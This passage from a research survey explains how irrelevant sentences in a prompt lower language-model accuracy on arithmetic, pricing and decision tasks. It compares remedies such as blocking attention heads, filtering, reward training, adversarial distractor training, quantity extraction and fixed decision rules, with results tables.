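These checks show where a mistake occurs but not how an irrelevant sentence affects the computation. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause inside five open models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. The layers of these models contain attention heads, small components that give a weight to each earlier word and add a weighted mixture of information from those words to the current position. The model produces the next word from the last position.

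One of their prompts is "The capital of Germany is", which should be followed by "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful." in front of it lowered the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds to a third against any word whose score stayed the same. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. A sentence about another capital, "The capital of France is Paris", raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows the model what kind of answer to give.

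The added sentence left the network's information about Germany effectively unchanged where Kukreja and colleagues measured it, so lost information doesn't explain why the answer moved. The heads that look up an answer in the text gave about 1 percent of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19 to 27 percent for a sentence that stated the answer, so attention to the wrong sentence doesn't explain it either.

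The researchers then scored every head by multiplying the share of its attention that went to the irrelevant text by the fall in its direct support for the right word. The highest-scoring heads, which they call intrusion heads, shift between 9 and 25 percent of their attention to irrelevant text when it appears and start to promote words from it, such as "Computers". Their support for "Berlin" falls mainly because they pass on less information from the question.

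This account fits some models much better than others. The heads' direct support for the right word fell by 2.95 in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but by less than 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Much of the fall disappeared when the baseline was neutral filler instead of an empty prompt, so any added text causes part of it.

To test whether these heads cause errors, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of them, roughly 1 percent of each model's heads, from attending to the added text at the last position. A blocked head spreads its attention over the remaining words, so a head that had put a fifth of its attention on the added text gives everything else 25 percent more weight. The team chose the heads using factual questions and kept the same ones for four other tasks. On the school arithmetic problems of Shi and colleagues, Mistral-7B solved 66 percent of the clean problems, 38 percent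 with an irrelevant sentence added, and 51 percent with the sentence still there but the heads blocked. Llama-3.1-8B solved 64, 47 and 59 percent.

Blocking the heads recovered an average of 56.9 percent of the lost accuracy across the four tasks. That average uses the 63.3 percent recovery reported for medical questions in the main results. A summary that compares all the methods on the same cases gives 45.3 percent for medical questions, which would lower the average to 52.4 percent. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also retrieve useful text, recovered only 30.5 percent. Replacing the network's whole state at the last position with its state on the clean prompt recovered 97.6 percent, but this requires already having the clean prompt, which could be given to the model directly.

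Kukreja and colleagues checked for over-filtering. When the added sentence stated the answer, blocking the chosen heads lowered the right word's probability by at most 2.4 percent of its value, compared with 7 to 17 percent for blocking the heads that specialise in retrieval. When useful and irrelevant text appeared together and the block covered both, the right word became less likely in three of the five models. In one medical test, an extra abstract had raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62 to 66 percent, and blocking the chosen heads reduced it to 57 percent.

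The method also requires someone to mark the text that the heads shouldn't attend to. For the mug shop, the tester would have to mark the sentence about supply, whether the limit was 60 or 30. Blocking heads also requires access to a model's internals, so a customer of a closed model can't do it.

*Lost in the Noise* gave a small reasoning model arithmetic problems with misleading numbers. The model attended far more to those numbers when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This doesn't show whether the attention caused the errors, because a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may attend to the numbers more.

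### Deleting the extra text

The most direct remedy is to remove commentary before the model reads the problem. A filter that deletes remarks about the market would have prevented the damage from Lee and Park's sentence about weak demand, but it would also delete a true report of weak demand, and no later step could recover it. If demand for mugs really fell to 80 − 2p, the best price would be 25. A shop whose filter deleted that report would keep charging 30 and earn 400 a week instead of 450.

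The supply limit shows how a filter can pass the distractor and fail the relevant twin. Suppose a model treats every limit as a target. A filter then deletes all sentences about supply, and the model solves the clean problem correctly:

| Version of the model | Limit of 60 (best price 30) | Limit of 30 (best price 35) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the limit as a target | 20, loses 200 | 35, loses nothing | 50% |
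| The same model with the filter | 30, loses nothing | 30, loses 150 | 50% |
| Treats the limit as "at most" | 30, loses nothing | 35, loses nothing | 100% |

On a test made only of distractors, the filter would raise accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. But balanced accuracy doesn't change, because the filter replaced one mistake with another.

Whether the filter saves money depends on how often limits bind. If a share s of the shop's limits are like the limit of 30 and the rest are like the limit of 60, the filter costs 150 × s a week on average, and treating limits as targets costs 200 × (1 − s). The filter is cheaper when s is below 57 percent, so a shop whose supplier often runs short would be worse off with it.

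### Instructions, imitation and rewards

An instruction leaves the facts in the prompt and asks the model to sort them. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped in the 2023 test by Shi and colleagues. *Lost in the Noise* compared a prompt designed for finding evidence in long texts with three kinds of training, on three open models:

- In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce worked answers.
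- In reinforcement learning with a reward for the answer, the model tries many answers and gets a reward for each correct one.
- In the third kind, the model also earns a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the text between special markers. A second model checks the passage against the known useful source.

The training questions came alone, with a useful hint, with a distractor, or with both. These are the scores, in percent, on tests with distractors that closely resemble the question:

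| Model and test | No treatment | Prompt | Imitation | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of 11 tests | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average of 11 tests | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of 11 tests | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 14.4 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 27.2 | 25.5 |
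| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, competition mathematics | 26.7 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, competition mathematics | 55.3 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 54.7 |

The prompt barely helped two of the models, and imitation made those two much worse. Rewards raised every average, but on mathematics, which matters most for pricing and inventory, the largest model did no better with rewards than without treatment.

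The averages also exaggerate some gains because they are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on one customer-service test rose from 0.8 to 7.2 percent, which alone would raise the average from 6.3 to about 17. With random documents as distractors, the reported average for Qwen3-4B after training with both rewards is 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven individual scores is 44.7.

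*Lost in the Noise* also tested tools that rewrite the prompt or keep notes for the model, but they helped little. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

The reward for finding the useful source is a better safeguard, since a model that ignores all added text can't earn it. Accuracy without distractors also rose. In a test that requires combining several useful documents mixed with misleading ones, all three models improved, from 29 to 32, from 26 to 45 and from 61 to 65.3 percent, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore documents. They may, however, have learned to recognise the hints by their style, because the writing instructions call for an encyclopedic tone in hints and long, verbose text in distractors. A relevant twin, worded like the distractor, would rule this out.

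Letting a model think longer does not reliably make its answers steadier. *Lost in the Noise* collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained misleading text, the longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model. This may be partly because confusion makes an answer both longer and wrong. Some reasoning can still help, since GPT-5.4 gave steadier answers at low reasoning effort than at none in *The Illusion of Robustness*.

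### Training on strong distractors

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of distractors in the training data. They built each problem in their benchmark, GSM-DC, from a diagram of quantities and the links between them. One path through the diagram leads to the answer, and every quantity off the path is a distractor. A problem might give the number of shops of several kinds on several campuses, with a question about one kind on one campus.

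Every sentence follows the same templates, and only the question determines which sentences matter. Asking about a different shop can turn a distractor into a needed fact, so a model can't pass by discarding sentences of a certain style.

The scoring penalizes over-filtering as well, because a solution path counts as correct only if it includes every needed quantity and no others. A stricter score, step accuracy, also requires each calculation to be right. Checking only final answers would be less informative because the benchmark does its arithmetic modulo 5, so a random guess would be right one time in five.

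The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. This is the share of new problems of the same lengths on which every step was correct:

| Distractors in the training problems | Tested with distractors | Tested without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| A moderate number | 65.8% | 69.4% |
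| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| A mixture of the three | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that had them, without lowering accuracy on problems that didn't. Training with only a few lowered accuracy on problems without distractors by about 15 points. A tester who looked only at results on problems with distractors would miss that drop.

The gain was smaller on problems with 16 to 22 steps, which were longer than any in the training data. On those problems, accuracy with distractors was 18.6 percent after training with many distractors and 13.2 percent after training with none. Yang and colleagues raised the 18.6 percent to 24.2 percent by adding a search, in which the model proposes several next steps, a separate model scores each partial solution, and the program continues from the best ones.

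The scoring model's bad training examples were correct solutions to which the researchers had added irrelevant quantities or arithmetic errors. None of these changes removed a needed quantity, so the model could favour short solutions that leave something out. Overall accuracy still rose, on both long and short problems, so any such bias was smaller than the benefit.

### Training against distractions that evolve

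A fixed set of training distractors becomes easier as the model learns it. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let the distractors improve along with the model. The same model acts as both the adversary, which writes a plausible but misleading hint for a mathematics problem, and the solver, which tries the problem with and without the hint.

The adversary's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed without the hint minus the share that succeed with it. If the solver gets 7 of 8 attempts right without the hint and 3 of 8 with it, the reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If the solver gets only 1 of 8 right without the hint, the reward is at most 0.125. The adversary therefore learns to target problems that the solver can normally solve. The solver receives ordinary rewards for correct answers, with or without the hint.

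Training raised Qwen3-4B's average score without hints on seven sets of math problems from 47.8 to 58.0 percent. Two standard methods with the same computing budget reached 52.1 and 53.7 percent. Hints that Gemini 3 Flash had written in advance helped less than hints that changed during training.

The benefit for ignoring irrelevant facts was less consistent. Zhang and colleagues measured how many points the model lost to irrelevant or distracting text on three other tests. The loss fell from 9.39 to 4.91 points on a general knowledge test and from 19.03 to 16.21 on a science test. The third test, GSMIR, consists of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant information and is the closest of the three to a pricing problem. Its loss was 2.96 points before training and 3.05 after. The average loss across the three tests fell from 10.46 to 8.06 points, entirely because of the two tests that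 are not about calculation.

The training distractions also differ from facts such as rent or a supply limit. These hints are typically half-true continuations of the mathematics that lead to a wrong answer, so the solver learns to resist bad advice, which is a different skill from ignoring a true but irrelevant fact.

Hints in this training are never meant to help, so there is a real risk that the model learns to distrust anything added to a problem, including a useful fact such as "The supplier can deliver at most 30 mugs a week." Its accuracy rose from 73.9 to 79.1 percent on problems with difficult changes to their structure, which suggests that it still reads the problem itself. But the reported tests don't include useful facts placed where the training put misleading ones.

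### Extracting the problem before computing

The form that lists unit cost, demand and limits helps to diagnose mistakes and can also prevent them. In *DAGGER*, the model turns an arithmetic problem into a list of quantities, marks each one as a distractor or not, and states which quantities each calculation uses. A program then works backwards from the final quantity and computes only the quantities needed to reach it.

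The researchers trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 3,000 worked examples and then on 3,000 questions with rewards for correct results. They didn't add any distractors to the training problems. These are the results of the 12-billion-parameter version on two sets of problems in Bangla:

| Method | First set, clean → with distractors | Second set, clean → with distractors |
|---|---|---|
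| Untrained, reasoning in words | 76.8% → 54.3% | 72.3% → 48.7% |
| Trained, extracting the quantities | 78.4% → 64.0% | 78.8% → 66.8% |

Extraction reduced the accuracy loss from about 23 points to between 12 and 14. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, which reasons at length, was slightly more accurate with distractors, at 70.5 and 66.9 percent, but its answers were about nine times as long. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma still lost 23 to 27 points with the method.

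The researchers also trained the larger model on the worked examples alone, without the distractor label, to measure the label's effect. On the second set, the label raised accuracy on problems with distractors from 60.4 to 65.4 percent. Accuracy on clean problems was 76.2 percent without the label and 76.8 percent with it. Almost every quantity in a clean problem is needed, so a model that marked many of them as distractors would have done worse there. This is some evidence against over-filtering, though clean problems don't test whether the model would keep an added fact that matters.

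Code alone did not protect against distractors. When GPT-4.1 wrote ordinary programs for problems with distractors, about 95 percent of the programs ran, but only 56.0 and 49.6 percent of the answers were correct. Reasoning in words scored 64.9 and 63.2 percent, and extraction scored 69.2 and 65.2 percent.

The *DAGGER* format covers only fixed calculations and can't represent uncertainty, so it doesn't fit the newsvendor problem directly. A fixed calculation gives the order of 225 once someone supplies the formula for the critical ratio, but the model would have to know to use that formula. A pricing or planning problem needs a solver instead of a chain of arithmetic.

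With a solver, the model no longer has to decide which facts matter. It can enter the supply limit as "at most 60" and the rent as a constant 200, and the solver returns a best price of 30 because neither fact changes it. If the limit is 30, the same formulation gives a price of 35. The model still has to enter each fact in the right place, because the solver can't correct a December rise in demand that the model has entered for June.

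### Fixed rules that decide

Basu and Chakraborty apply the same division of labour to decisions such as hiring and lending. The model extracts features such as a credit score and a debt ratio, and a program with fixed rules makes the decision. They tested this setup with pairs of cases that differ only in a person's name or group, the prestige of a source, or whether the same fact is worded positively or negatively.

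The share of decisions that changed fell for seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49 percent. Kimi K2.5 went from 5.5 percent to zero in 473 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 5.3 to 0.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which started at 1.3 percent, didn't improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to inconsistent extraction. But the increase may be chance, because the 3.7 percent comes from only 300 pairs, and a true rate of 6 percent could produce that result in a sample that small.

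Changing only punctuation or a synonym altered about 5 percent of decisions. Swapping irrelevant details altered 4.3 percent across all models, so the overall rate doesn't show an effect beyond ordinary variation. Finance is the clear exception. Changing the prestige of the source altered 22.6 percent of investment decisions when models decided directly and 10.3 percent when they used the fixed rules.

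Some of these changes may not have been mistakes. One example gives the same company figures but attributes the analysis either to a leading bank's analyst or to an amateur's blog. The source is irrelevant only if the reader can take the figures as given. Otherwise, an investor may reasonably trust the bank more. Similarly, a rival's price is irrelevant to the mug shop's decision only if the shop's demand formula can be taken as given.

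Fixed rules made decisions less steady in one field, education. Education decisions hardly changed when the models made them directly. When the models extracted ratings and a program applied fixed rules to them, the decisions changed in 16.3 percent of the pairs that differed in wording and 12.2 percent of those that differed in prestige. A likely reason is that the extracted ratings sometimes shifted slightly, such as from "strong" to "moderate", and the rules, though applied consistently, turned those shifts into different decisions.

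When decisions still changed, the researchers used those cases to correct the extraction instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, decisions changed in 6.0 percent of pairs when made directly, 1.7 percent when made by rule, and 1.3 percent after the correction. The number of changed pairs fell only from five to four after the correction, which is little evidence that it works.

These figures count only changes that shouldn't happen, so rules that approved every loan would score a perfect zero, as would a form without a field for a fact that matters. In the mug shop, a form with fields only for the unit cost and the demand formula gives 30 whether the limit is 60 or 30. Chun and Elkins' mortgage case includes the control this test needs, a version in which the applicant's credit score meets the threshold.
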